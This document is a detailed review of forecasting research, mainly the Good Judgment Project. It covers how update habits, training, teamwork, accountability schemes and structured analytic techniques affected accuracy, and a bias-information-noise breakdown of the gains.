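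The passage of time alone can justify revising a forecast. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening within 100 days, with the same chance each day until it happens. If it hasn't happened by day 50, the remaining chance is about 10.6%, and by day 90 it is about 2%. If the event never happens, a forecaster who stays at 20% scores 0.08 every day, while one who lowers the forecast to 10.6% on day 50 averages 0.051. That single update lowers the average score by more than a third, even though the forecaster has learned only that the event hasn't happened yet.

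Forecasters had many chances to improve their accuracy by lowering their forecasts as deadlines approached. Timing mattered on 92% of the tournament's questions, and where there was a clear status quo, it held 77% of the time. To test whether frequent updaters were more accurate only because they did this better, Atanasov and colleagues looked separately at the questions where timing mattered and the status quo held. The coefficient for update frequency was −0.053 on those questions and −0.045 on all others. If lowering forecasts near deadlines were the whole explanation, the coefficient on the other questions should have been near zero or even positive. But only 165 people had answered enough of those other questions to be included, so the estimate is rough.

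Another analysis helps separate the effect of revising from the effect of having a recent forecast. It covers individual forecasts and accounts for when someone made each one and how many they had already made on that question. A forecast made at a question's close was about 0.73 standard deviations better than one made at its opening. At any given moment, though, someone's fifth forecast was only about 0.05 standard deviations better than a first one. Frequent revisers were still 0.08 to 0.11 standard deviations better than others at the same point and on the same attempt, so they seem to have had some additional skill or information.

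I therefore expect most of the value of revising to come from replacing outdated forecasts. A forecaster who first looks at a question on day 60 can do nearly as well that day as one who has already looked at it four times, but the first forecaster has lost the score for days 1 to 59.

The tournament assigned forecasters their group's average score for the days before their first forecast, so late starters gave up the chance to beat that average then.

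The scoring also helps to explain the finding on confirmation. An unchanged forecast continued to count, so entering the same number again had no effect on the score and can't have made anybody less accurate. Confirmations probably mark occasions when people returned to a question and missed a reason to change their forecast. People who confirmed more also logged in more and still did slightly worse, so activity isn't always useful.

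### Whether smaller steps would help

Atanasov and colleagues used a simulation to test whether forecasters would be more accurate if they took smaller steps. They kept each person's first forecast, multiplied every later change by a fixed factor, and scored the resulting final forecast. The forecaster in the Assad example actually finished at 9%. With changes 30% smaller, she would have gone from 25% to 39% and then to 13.8%. With changes 30% larger, she would have gone from 25% to 51% and then to 4.2%. Assad was still president on the deadline, so larger steps would have made her final forecast more accurate.

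Larger updates would have helped most people, though only a little. Shrinking everyone's updates made scores worse by up to 4%, and enlarging them by 20 to 30% improved scores by 0.3%. About 65% of participants would have done better with larger updates and 25% with smaller ones. Even the people who made small updates would have gained 0.7% from larger ones. Their final forecasts scored 0.22 on average, against 0.29 for people who made large updates, a far bigger gap than any adjustment to update size could close.

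The simulation tests whether people changed their forecasts enough overall, but it can't detect overreactions that they later reversed. Multiplying every change by 1.3 multiplies the net change from the first forecast to the last by 1.3, unless a forecast hits 0% or 100%. A forecaster who goes up 40 points on a headline and comes back down a week later ends up where she began, whatever the factor.

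A second test does count those reversals. If a forecaster always responds correctly to evidence, the squared changes in a forecast, including the final jump to 0% or 100% when the question resolves, should on average add up to *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the first forecast. In the Assad example, the squared changes are 0.04, 0.1296 and 0.0081, which total 0.178. The expected total is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.188, so her forecasts moved by about the right amount even though they look jumpy.

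Most participants moved too much by this standard. The average excess was 0.074 for large-step forecasters and only 0.006 for small-step ones. This seems to contradict the simulation, in which people moved slightly too little, but a bad first forecast can produce excess movement without any overreaction. Suppose someone gives 90% to events that happen 70% of the time and never revises. The average squared jump at resolution is 0.25, compared with the 0.09 expected if the 90% forecasts were accurate. Overconfident first forecasts could explain much of the excess, and would also fit the finding that small-step forecasters mainly start better.

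Small updates may suit the tournament's questions better than other kinds of questions. On questions where timing didn't matter or the status quo changed, the coefficient for update magnitude fell from 0.087 to 0.028, which was not distinguishable from zero in that sample. Atanasov and colleagues think their results would hold if more questions had ended in change, but their breakdown only weakly supports this for update size. They are more cautious about sports and clinical trials, where a single event can justify a large update.

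A 2009 study of supply-chain planning by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues found that when experts adjusted a statistical model's forecasts, small adjustments made the forecasts less accurate, while large ones made them more accurate. One possible reason is that the experts made small changes to look diligent. Another is that people may judge the reliability of their own past forecasts better than that of a model's forecasts.

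### Superforecasters and diminishing returns

Superforecasters made an average of 5.1 forecasts per question, compared with 2.0 in the main sample, and changed their forecasts by 11 points at a time instead of 20. Among 175 superforecasters working in teams, the coefficient for magnitude was almost the same as for everyone else (0.100 compared with 0.098). The coefficient for frequency was about a third smaller (−0.053 compared with −0.079) and was no longer statistically significant.

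One explanation is diminishing returns, since a second forecast replaces an outdated number but a sixth may only add a reaction to minor news. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar flattening in an AI agent, whose average score improved over a research run but hardly changed in the last quarter of the run. The evidence for superforecasters is thin, however, because the frequency coefficient has a standard error of 0.034, so its true value could easily be zero or as large as in the main sample. Superforecasters could also read their teammates' reasoning, so their own revisions may have mattered less.

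### Whether training worked through updating

Training is the only part of the study that starts from random assignment. Trained forecasters made updates 12% smaller than untrained ones did (19 points compared with 22). They also made 15% more forecasts per question (2.2 compared with 1.9), though that difference could be due to chance.

Atanasov and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the benefit of training came through each habit. The method multiplies training's effect on a habit by that habit's association with accuracy. Training reduced step size by 0.22 standard deviations. Among people with the same training status, a step size one standard deviation smaller was associated with a standardised Brier score 0.13 better. The product is about 0.029, which is 29% of training's total effect of 0.098.

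| Habit | Share of the training effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Update magnitude | 29% | 9% to 55% |
| Update frequency | 17% | −2% to 35% |
| Confirmation | Less than 1% | −5% to 22% |

The interval for frequency includes zero, so training may have had no effect through more frequent revising. The shares for frequency and magnitude cannot be added to get 46%, because they come from separate models and the two habits overlap.

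The larger problem is that only the first link in each chain comes from the experiment, because the project randomly assigned training but not step size. The second link is a correlation between step size and accuracy, which can be read as causal only if nothing else affects both.

The study's central finding suggests that a better first forecast could lead to both smaller updates and better accuracy. Suppose training teaches people to start from a base rate, so a trained forecaster begins at 80% on an event that an untrained one puts at 60%. Both reach 95% halfway through the question, and the event happens. The trained forecaster has moved 15 points and has an average Brier score of 0.043, while the untrained one has moved 35 points and averages 0.163 (lower is better). The whole benefit comes from the better start, but a mediation analysis would attribute part of it to the smaller steps.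 In the simulation, shrinking people's steps without improving their first forecasts made them less accurate, which is consistent with this explanation.

The choice of sample also complicates the comparison between trained and untrained people. The analysis includes only people who revised on at least ten questions, and training may have affected who reached that threshold. If it encouraged some less committed people to revise just enough to qualify, the two groups in the sample are no longer comparable, even though training was randomly assigned. Small steps and frequent revising also predicted accuracy at the looser and stricter thresholds reported in the paper. That is reassuring about those habits, but it doesn't restore the original random comparison.

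Researchers could test the effect of update frequency more cleanly by sending reminders to a randomly chosen half of the forecasters and checking whether their scores improved. Update size is harder to assign sensibly, because the right size depends on how wrong the previous forecast was. Researchers could instead give a random half of the forecasters a good base rate before their first forecast, without mentioning updating, and check whether their later updates were smaller.

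## Randomised trials of training, teamwork and analytic procedures

The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned forecasters to training and to teams, and ran the training experiment for all four seasons of the tournament. Later trials tested a technique that intelligence agencies teach their analysts, and compared judging forecasters by their procedure with judging them by their results. Some of these methods improved accuracy, but others, including the intelligence agencies' technique, did not.

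### Training and teams in the first two seasons

In the first season, Mellers and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,593 participants in nine groups, not counting the prediction markets. Each group received no training, scenario training or probability training, and its members worked alone, saw the crowd's forecasts or worked in a team. Scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures, use decision trees and avoid predicting too much change. Probability training taught them to look for base rates, average estimates from models, polls and experts, extrapolate trends and watch for overconfidence.

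The online teams had up to 25 members, who could share articles and argue. They also received extra instruction in explaining their forecasts and criticising each other constructively, so the measured effect of teamwork includes any effect of that instruction.

Both kinds of training improved accuracy, and probability training improved it more (p = 0.026 for the difference). People who saw the crowd's forecasts beat people who worked alone, and teams beat both.

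The paper gives each group's Brier score for forecasts made in the first week of a question, the middle two weeks and the last week. The table averages these across groups to show how much each treatment lowered the score, on a scale of 0 to 2. For comparison, untrained people working alone in the first season scored 0.44 in the first week and 0.31 in the last.

| Treatment | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
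|---|---|---|---|
| Season 1: probability training instead of none | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Season 1: scenario training instead of none | 0.040 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Season 1: seeing the crowd instead of working alone | 0.027 | 0.017 | 0.027 |
| Season 1: teams instead of working alone | 0.040 | 0.067 | 0.080 |
| Season 2: probability training instead of none | 0.010 | 0.035 | 0.010 |
| Season 2: teams instead of working alone | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.090 |

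In the first season, probability training helped from the first week, which is consistent with it mainly teaching people to make better initial estimates. The benefit of working in teams doubled between the first week and the last, when there was more news to share. Scenario training improved early forecasts, but most of that advantage was gone by the later weeks.

The second season dropped scenario training and the crowd display. People who had seen the crowd's forecasts were randomly assigned to work in teams or alone, and people who had received scenario training were randomly assigned to probability training or no training. Everyone else kept their earlier treatment, except for the 60 best forecasters, who became superforecasters. New recruits were randomly assigned to treatments, but 86% of the participants were returning.

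Training and teamwork both helped again, though their benefits overlapped. Untrained people working alone were much less accurate than everyone else, while trained and untrained teams did about equally well in the last week of a question, both scoring 0.16. Training may matter less when teammates will point out a neglected base rate.

Training improved calibration and discrimination. Every group was overconfident, the untrained more than the trained. Forecasts of 100% were the worst calibrated. Those made in the first fifth of the period a question was open were right about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for those made in the last fifth.

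### Four seasons of training

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers all four seasons of the training experiment. It includes only individual forecasters who attempted more than 30 questions in a season.

| Season | Untrained: people and Brier score | Trained: people and Brier score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability training | 152 people, 0.42 | 119 people, 0.38 | 10% |
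| 1, scenario training | 152 people, 0.42 | 113 people, 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | 194 people, 0.39 | 205 people, 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 116 people, 0.34 | 97 people, 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 131 people, 0.38 | 102 people, 0.35 | 7% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 6% to 11%, although its table has 12% for the second season. Forecasters differed widely, so a gain of this size moves a person up the rankings only moderately. If scores followed a bell curve, the average trained forecaster would have beaten about 60% of untrained forecasters in the fourth season and 73% in the second.

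The project kept expanding the module, combining scenario and probability training in the second season and adding political science in the third. The gains were smaller in the last two seasons, so there is no sign that the extra material helped. The seasons are only roughly comparable, though, because the questions and the volunteers changed.

Chang and colleagues designed the module to take less than an hour. A later paper from the same project describes the fourth-season version as taking 90 minutes, which is still short compared with a season of about nine months.

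Experience alone helped forecasters less than a short training module did, even though returning forecasters had received scores on dozens of questions. In the second season, untrained forecasters who had already spent a season in the tournament scored 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers. In the third season the returning group did worse than the newcomers (0.36 compared with 0.33), but by then the newcomers included people from rival research teams.

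Chang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that practice helps, because people who made more forecasts per question ("targeted practice") were more accurate in most seasons. Forecasts per question is the same measure of update frequency that Atanasov and colleagues studied, and it is hard to interpret for the same reason, since nobody assigned it. The total number of forecasts a person made, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of practice, was slightly lower among trained people in every season.

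Cognitive ability, measured by a composite of tests of numeracy, visual patterns and resistance to tempting wrong answers, predicted accuracy in all four seasons. Grit and open-mindedness mostly did not. Probability training helped high and low scorers about equally. Only scenario training in the first season seems to have helped lower scorers more. A manager could therefore train everyone without first working out who would benefit. Ability, training, motivation and update frequency together explained only 10% to 20% of the variation in accuracy.

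### The items in CHAMPS KNOW

From the third season, the project summarised the module with the acronym CHAMPS KNOW. The first six letters stand for principles of probabilistic reasoning and the last four for principles of political analysis. In the fourth season, when trained people explained a forecast, they could tick boxes to show which principles they had used. The table shows the average standardised Brier score of the forecasts for which people ticked each principle. Lower scores are better.

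| Item | What it taught | Explanations | Standardised Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | Find similar past events and their base rate | 580 | 0.17 |
| Hunt for the right information | Where and how to look for evidence | 2,992 | 0.38 |
| Adjust and update | Revise for new events and the passage of time | 1,239 | 0.44 |
| Mathematical and statistical models | Use formal models where they exist | 453 | 0.26 |
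| Post-mortem analysis | Review past mistakes and successes | 88 | 1.04 |
| Select the right level of effort | Spend time where it is most likely to pay off | 330 | 0.26 |
| Know the power players | Work out what leaders want and can do | 1,506 | 0.36 |
| Norms and protocols | Learn the rules that institutions follow | 847 | 0.44 |
| Other perspectives | Look beyond leaders, for example to popular movements | 531 | 0.63 |
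| Wildcards | Allow for accidents and shocks | 400 | 0.40 |
| *Trained, no box ticked* | | 2,087 | 0.37 |
| *Untrained* | | 6,622 | 0.49 |

Comparison classes were the only item with a statistically reliable link to better accuracy. Post-mortems and other perspectives were reliably linked to worse accuracy. Forecasts that cited models or the right level of effort scored well, but the differences could be due to chance. Chang and colleagues also set aside post-mortems and other perspectives and tested the remaining items in two groups. The probabilistic principles were linked to better accuracy, but the political ones were not.

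The paper illustrates comparison classes with the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003. Eight of 194 countries, about 4%, had or probably had nuclear weapons. Counting chemical and biological weapons as well raises the figure to 13%, and limiting the count to the Middle East gives 3 of 18 countries, or 17%. The base rate depends on the choice of class, but all three figures are far below the near-certainty that policymakers took from the intelligence. Justifying a higher probability would have required strong evidence about Iraq.

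People used comparison classes in fewer than one in ten explanations, although this was the best-supported part of the training. They cited searching for information in nearly half, but those forecasts were no better than ones with no box ticked. Forecasts that cited "adjust and update" were no more accurate either. The module gives advice about both effort and method, and these data favour the advice about method.

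They are still weak evidence about which items work, because forecasters chose the boxes themselves. Someone is more likely to cite a base rate on a question that has an obvious one, and such questions may suit forecasters who use base rates. People write post-mortems after a forecast has gone wrong, which probably explains the very poor score for that item. The analysis also treats each explanation as independent, although one person could write dozens. To find out what base rates contribute, the project would have had to teach them to one random group and teach the rest of the module to another.

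### Whether the gain came from method

Because people were assigned to training at random, the experiment shows that offering them the module made them more accurate. It is weaker evidence that the method taught in the module caused the improvement, because the untrained group received no module of any kind. Trained people may have felt more committed to the project or taken the task more seriously. In the fourth season they also had the tick boxes, which reminded them of the principles whenever they explained a forecast.

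Scenario training partly addresses this worry. It took the same time and used the same interactive format as probability training, so any general boost from being trained should have appeared in both groups. Probability training beat scenario training across all three ways of working. In the first-season table, scenario training had a little over a third of the effect of probability training, averaged over the three periods. If all of the scenario gain came from commitment, nearly two thirds of the probability gain would still come from the content of the probability training. That share could well be larger, because scenario training also taught some sensible habits.

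Among people working alone, however, Chang and colleagues found no difference between the two modules. The scores that Mellers and colleagues report show that the advantage of probability training came from teams and from people who could see the crowd. In the last week of a question, probability training was 0.05 better than scenario training in both of these groups, while people working alone scored 0.29 after either module. So for people working alone, the comparison with scenario training doesn't rule out that any training would have helped.

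The time people spent is more useful evidence of whether training worked by making them more motivated, since more motivated people should have put in more hours. In the fourth season, untrained forecasters reported spending 4.1 hours a week on forecasting and writing explanations, and trained forecasters reported 3.7, a difference that could be due to chance. Trained forecasters also tried fewer questions in the first season.

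Trained forecasters revised their forecasts slightly more often. In the first season, for example, they made 1.58 forecasts per question, compared with 1.35 for untrained forecasters. But when Chang and colleagues held the number of revisions constant, the estimated effect of training hardly changed in any season. Atanasov and colleagues likewise found that update frequency explained little of the effect of training. Training may have led people to spread the same hours over fewer questions, which would be a change in method more than in effort.

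Attrition was low, at 7% of participants in the first season and 3% in the second. The rule requiring participants to answer more than 30 questions is a bigger concern, because it left 152 untrained people but only 119 with probability training and 113 with scenario training. If training discouraged casual participants from reaching the threshold, the remaining trained people would be unusually committed.

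Removing people under the 30-question rule probably doesn't explain the result. Adding 33 people back to the probability group would make it as large as the untrained group. To cancel the gain, those 33 would have to score about one and a half standard deviations worse than the average untrained person. The gain was the largest of the four in the second season, when the groups were almost equal in size. Mellers and colleagues also found a clear gain without the 30-question rule.

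Newcomers provide another check on the effect of training, because returning forecasters had already chosen to stay for another season. Training improved newcomers' scores by 10% in the second season, 3% in the third and 7% in the fourth. None of these gains is statistically significant alone, but the pooled advantage is 0.07 in standardised Brier score, nearly three times its standard error. Training therefore probably helped newcomers, but less than it helped returning forecasters, who gained 13% and 9% in the second and third seasons.

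### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies had procedures for improving judgement long before the tournament. After the September 11 attacks and the failure over Iraqi weapons, a 2004 law required American analysts to use "structured analytic techniques", and Britain made similar reforms. Agencies adopted these techniques mostly because they looked sensible. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested one of the best known, analysis of competing hypotheses.

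The analyst draws a grid with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, then rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 to 2. The analyst removes evidence that doesn't distinguish between the hypotheses and adds up only the negative ratings. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks as the most likely.

Because the technique ignores positive ratings, it can favour a hypothesis with much weaker support. Suppose four pieces of evidence strongly support hypothesis A and one strongly contradicts it, giving ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2. Hypothesis B has one piece of weak support, one weak contradiction and three neutral ratings. A scores −2 and B scores −1, so the technique ranks B as more likely. It also doesn't require analysts to consider base rates, the one element of CHAMPS KNOW with a reliable link to better accuracy.

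Mandel and colleagues randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to learn the technique and use it on a problem, or to solve the problem however they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a detained man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. Assuming the characteristics are independent within each tribe, the correct probabilities are 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

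Analysts who used the technique gave probabilities that were off by 0.26 on average, compared with 0.21 for those who did not. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Its confidence interval runs from 0.11 worse to 0.02 better with the technique, so the technique might still help slightly, but a large benefit is unlikely. The technique helped analysts judge which evidence was useful. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with a statistical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the other group, but this did not lead to better probabilities.

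Both groups did badly. The four probabilities should add up to 100%, but their sum averaged 177% with the technique and 154% without it. Ignoring the evidence about the man and giving the four base rates would have produced an error of only about 0.10, and answering 25% for each tribe would have produced about 0.13, both well below either group's error.

Simple arithmetic helped far more than the technique. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% cut the average error by 35%, and averaging all 50 analysts' adjusted answers brought the total reduction to 61%. Averaging the answers of just two or three analysts gave most of the benefit of averaging.

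The trial was small, used one artificial problem and involved mostly inexperienced analysts, who averaged 14 months in the job, but it is one of very few to measure whether a structured technique improves the accuracy of probabilities. Mandel and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which the technique reduced confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) among non-analysts but had no effect on analysts. The result for scenario training is more favourable to official methods, because Chang and colleagues designed it to resemble training that the intelligence community already used.

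### Rewarding procedure or results

Organisations can also encourage a method by holding people accountable for following it. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, tested this in the tournament's fourth season with 1,850 people who had all taken the CHAMPS KNOW module. The project randomly assigned them to be accountable for their results, their process or both equally. Some worked alone and others in teams.

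People accountable for results received accuracy scores as questions resolved. People accountable for process received a monthly score out of 100. Half of it came from other forecasters' ratings of how useful their explanations were and how well they applied the training. The other half came from counts of their forecasts per question, the links they included, their clicks on news stories and their important comments. The researchers chose these measures because they had been the best predictors of accuracy in the previous three seasons.

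The process group did worst. Averaging the forecasts within each group gave Brier scores of 0.277 for accountability for results, 0.297 for the mixture and 0.330 for process. When forecasters were scored individually, the process group was only 0.018 behind the results group. The two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but the results group was more accurate on later ones.

Chang and colleagues argue that people judged on results were freer to experiment and learn from their mistakes. But the groups also got different feedback. The process group learned how questions had resolved but saw its accuracy scores only after the season ended, and it didn't know exactly which habits earned points. A sample feedback letter in the paper's appendix, *Supplementary Examples and Analyses*, may have confused people further. It was for the process group but begins with a statement that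 the project will judge them on the accuracy of their forecasts.

Among people working alone, 78% of the process group stayed, compared with 86% of the results group. If the least committed people left, this should have raised the process group's scores, so the higher dropout rate probably doesn't explain why they were poor.

The appendix also reports that in all three groups, people who cited more CHAMPS KNOW principles in their explanations were more accurate. Yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to cite them, was the least accurate. Awarding points for using the principles didn't produce the accuracy seen in forecasters who used them by choice. Getting forecasters to copy habits that tournament records associate with accuracy may therefore not improve their forecasts.

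Accountability for process had one clear benefit. Explanations from that group persuaded readers to change their forecasts 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the results group. Those changes improved accuracy about 85% of the time for both groups. The more persuasive explanations were mostly longer and cited more principles.

In one of the trial's comparisons, training did not clearly improve the average forecast. Among people accountable for results, the trained group's average forecast scored 0.277 and an untrained group's scored 0.269, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet training improved individuals' scores by 7% in the same season. Averaging many forecasts may already remove much of the error that training would have removed from each one. If so, training is more useful to someone who relies on a single forecaster than to someone who can average hundreds.

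Chang and colleagues found a much larger gap between accountability for results (0.28) and no accountability (0.41), but that comparison is hard to interpret because the group without accountability received neither training nor feedback. They also warn that the groups were not well matched. Evidence from other tasks is also mixed. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a University of Pennsylvania dissertation, found that accountability generally didn't help on tasks involving a lot of chance or political controversy, and sometimes made judgement worse.

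### The missing trials of effort

None of these experiments randomly assigned forecasters to spend twice as long on a question or to update every week. IARPA's later Hybrid Forecasting Competition assigned forecasters at random, as Himmelstein and colleagues explain, but it compared research groups' whole systems for combining people with machines. The accountability trial came closer because it rewarded revisions and clicks on news stories, but it didn't tell forecasters that it was rewarding these behaviours, and it combined them with ratings of people's explanations.

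The closest study to a trial of updating is Mandal, Radanović and Parkes (2020), *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*. They paid 891 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to forecast 18 questions over one week in October 2018, under four payment schemes. The first group was paid for accuracy at the end of the week and reminded daily to update. The second was paid every day according to how well its forecasts agreed with other workers' forecasts. The third received half its pay each way. The fourth was paid for accuracy at the end of the week, and its members were told each day which quarter of the group they were in for agreement with others. Expected pay was the same in all four groups.

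Workers with daily payments returned more often, revised more often and changed their forecasts by more than those with reminders alone, but they were not more accurate. On a scale where 1 is perfect, final forecasts averaged 0.725 with reminders alone, 0.720 with daily payments only and 0.717 with a mixture. The extra revisions did not improve accuracy even on questions with a steady flow of news, such as whether Bitcoin would rise above $6,500.

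This result suggests that paying for more updates does not by itself improve forecasts, but forecasts have little time to become outdated in a week. The daily payments also rewarded agreement with other people, which may have pulled the extra revisions towards what workers expected others to say. The paper doesn't specify how workers were allocated to the schemes, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

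The team experiments provide the best randomised evidence about effort, because being on a team gave people a reason to work harder. Team members saw their team's score on a leaderboard, and their colleagues could see whether they contributed. But teams revised only slightly more, averaging 1.5 forecasts per question in the first season compared with 1.3 for people working alone, and they tried fewer questions. The benefit of teams remained after Mellers and colleagues adjusted for the number of forecasts and the date of the first one. The path model from the first two seasons attributed nearly a third of the benefit to revising and deliberation, although the experiments did not assign people to do either.

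People who could see the crowd's forecasts made 1.3 forecasts per question, the same as people who saw no one else's forecasts, but they were more accurate. Their advantage was between a third and a half of the advantage of teams, so a good part of the team advantage may come from information that people could get without working harder. The rest combines the effects of shared articles, discussion, extra instruction and motivation. Within teams, people who wrote more comments were more accurate, with correlations of −0.19 and −0.22 between comments and Brier scores in the two seasons. But they chose how much to write, so discussion may improve forecasts, or good forecasters may have more to say.

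## Splitting accuracy gains into bias, information and noise

Calibration and discrimination describe a forecaster's errors but don't always show what caused them. Someone who discriminates poorly may know too little, or may know a lot but judge it inconsistently, and reading more news would help only with the first problem. For example, discrimination accounted for most of the gap between the best and worst groups of updaters, but that gap could reflect better knowledge, steadier judgement or both.

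The BIN model (for bias, information and noise) tries to separate these causes. In *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021), Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues applied it to all four seasons of the Good Judgment Project. Mellers and Tetlock, who led the project, were co-authors.

### Three forecasters with nearly the same score

The paper introduces the model with an example in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. Someone who knows nothing should say 25%. Someone who has seen the first toss should say 0% after tails and 50% after heads. An extended version of the example has three forecasters with almost the same Brier score, on the 0 to 1 scale, for different reasons.

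| Forecaster | Forecasts | Bias | Information | Noise | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed: has seen neither toss | Always 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.188 |
| Noisy: has seen the first toss but reacts to irrelevant rumours | 0% after tails; 15% or 85% at random after heads | 0 | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.186 |
| Biased: has seen the first toss but adds 25 points to every forecast | 25% after tails; 75% after heads | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0 | 0.188 |

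Bias is the average forecast minus the base rate. Information is the covariance between forecasts and outcomes, a measure of how far they rise and fall together. Noise is the variance of the forecasts minus that covariance. In this simple version they add up exactly:

Brier score = variability + bias² + noise − information

Variability is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.188, which is what anyone would score by always giving the base rate.

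Each of the three could improve to 0.125, but in different ways. The uninformed forecaster needs to see the first toss. Noisy forecasters hear different rumours, so averaging many of them would bring their forecast after heads back to 50%. Averaging would not change the biased forecast, so someone would have to notice the pattern and subtract 25 points.

### The model's variables

Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so the forecasts of someone with a strong upward bias have little room to vary, which makes bias hard to separate from noise. The full model avoids this by using unbounded hidden scores. It treats an event as the result of many signals, past and future, that make it more or less likely. Their total is *Z\**, and the event happens if *Z\** is above zero. A forecaster forms an impression, *Z*, from some of these signals and some irrelevant ones.

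| Variable | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, *μ* | Average of *Z* minus average of *Z\** | Above 0, the forecaster overestimates the event's chances |
| Information, *γ* | Covariance of *Z* and *Z\** | From 0, no relevant knowledge, to 1, complete knowledge |
| Noise, *δ* | Variance of *Z* minus that covariance | From 0 upwards, with no limit |

Both scores follow a normal distribution, and *Z\** has a variance of 1. The forecaster turns the impression into a probability:

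*p* = Φ(*Z* / √(1 − *γ*))

Φ converts a score on the normal curve into a probability. Dividing by √(1 − *γ*) makes forecasts more extreme when the forecaster knows more.

Researchers see only the forecasts and the outcomes, so they have to infer bias, information and noise from many questions. Forecasts that are too high or too low on average indicate bias. The more closely forecasts follow outcomes, the higher the estimate of information, and any remaining spread counts as noise. Satopää and colleagues estimated all three together for the two groups in each comparison, using Bayesian methods that also give the probability that one group is, for example, less noisy than the other. The estimates describe groups, not individuals.

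Dividing up a gain in accuracy is harder, because the components interact. Suppose a group's forecasts jump between 0% and 100% at random, for a Brier score of 0.5, and then become perfect, for a score of 0. If the noise is removed first, the group always forecasts 50%, which improves the score by 0.25, and adding information then improves it by another 0.25. If information is added first, the score doesn't improve, because the noise overwhelms the information, and removing the noise then accounts for the whole 0.5. The paper averages each component's contribution over every possible order, a method called the Shapley value, which here attributes 0.375 to noise and 0.125 to information.

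### What training, teams and selection changed

Satopää and colleagues used yes/no questions that stayed open for at most 180 days, and took each person's forecast 30 days before the question resolved. They recoded the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, which happened about 19% of the time. Each comparison covers 87 to 191 questions.

The table shows how much of the comparison group's Brier score each component removed, with its share of the total gain in brackets.

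| Comparison | Noise | Bias | Information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, people working alone | 6.2% (89%) | 0.8% (11%) | 0.0% (0%) | 7.0% |
| Training, people in teams | 10.0% (82%) | 0.9% (7%) | 1.3% (11%) | 12.2% |
| Teams, untrained people | 8.3% (59%) | 3.7% (26%) | 2.0% (14%) | 14.0% |
| Teams, trained people | 8.1% (45%) | 6.0% (34%) | 3.8% (21%) | 17.9% |
| Superforecasters instead of ordinary trained teams | 16.9% (51%) | 10.0% (30%) | 6.4% (19%) | 33.3% |
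| Superforecasters instead of untrained people working alone | 23.5% (50%) | 15.0% (32%) | 8.1% (17%) | 46.6% |

Training improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. Among people working alone, it cut the noise estimate from 0.91 to 0.70 and left information at 0.34. Working in a team improved all three components. Among trained people, it raised information from 0.31 to 0.45 and lowered bias from 0.42 to 0.31.

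Superforecasters had the most information (0.60) and the least noise (0.28), as one would expect of people chosen for their accuracy. Their lower bias is less certain than it looks in the table. The model gives a 73% probability that they were less biased than ordinary trained teams, and virtually 100% that they had more information and less noise.

About ten days before questions resolved, superforecasters became more biased than ordinary teams, because their forecasts of change fell too low. Satopää and colleagues suspect that competition for first place caused this. Someone who believes an event has a 5% chance but enters 0.5% gets a slightly better score whenever it doesn't happen, and may decide that the risk of an occasional large penalty is worth taking.

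INSEAD Knowledge's *The Secret Ingredients of ‘Superforecasting’*, an article by Satopää, attributes about 50% of the accuracy improvements to less noise, 25% to less bias and 25% to more information. In the paper, those figures are roughly the shares each component would contribute if a group's forecasts became perfect. They are close to the actual shares for superforecasters but far from those for training.

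The model also underestimates some of the gains. Trained people scored about a quarter better in teams than alone (0.14 against 0.19), but the model estimates a gain of 18%. Superforecasters scored 58% better than untrained people working alone (0.08 against 0.19), but the model estimates 47%. The bias, information and noise shares therefore cover only the part of the gain that the model reproduces.

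### How effort and method fit the components

More effort should mainly add information, since a forecaster who reads more will find more relevant signals. Following a procedure should mainly reduce bias and noise, by making people treat similar questions alike. The training results fit the prediction about procedures well. Trained people didn't work longer hours than untrained people, and trained people who worked alone gained no information.

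The team results also partly fit. Team members shared articles and deliberated longer, and they gained information. Their advantage in information grew as the resolution date approached and news accumulated, while their advantage in bias was larger at longer horizons.

But teams, the closest thing to an experiment on effort in these data, gained more from reduced noise than from added information. Satopää and colleagues suggest that people made fewer wild forecasts because teammates could see their predictions. Extra reading could even increase noise, since people who search widely also pick up misleading stories, as Satopää points out in INSEAD Knowledge.

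Training also hardly reduced bias, although its designers meant it to correct errors such as neglecting base rates. Trained people working alone overestimated the chance of change almost as much as untrained people (0.45 compared with 0.46). One likely reason is that finding a base rate takes work, and trained people seldom cited one when they explained their forecasts. A procedure may reduce bias only if people make the effort to follow it.

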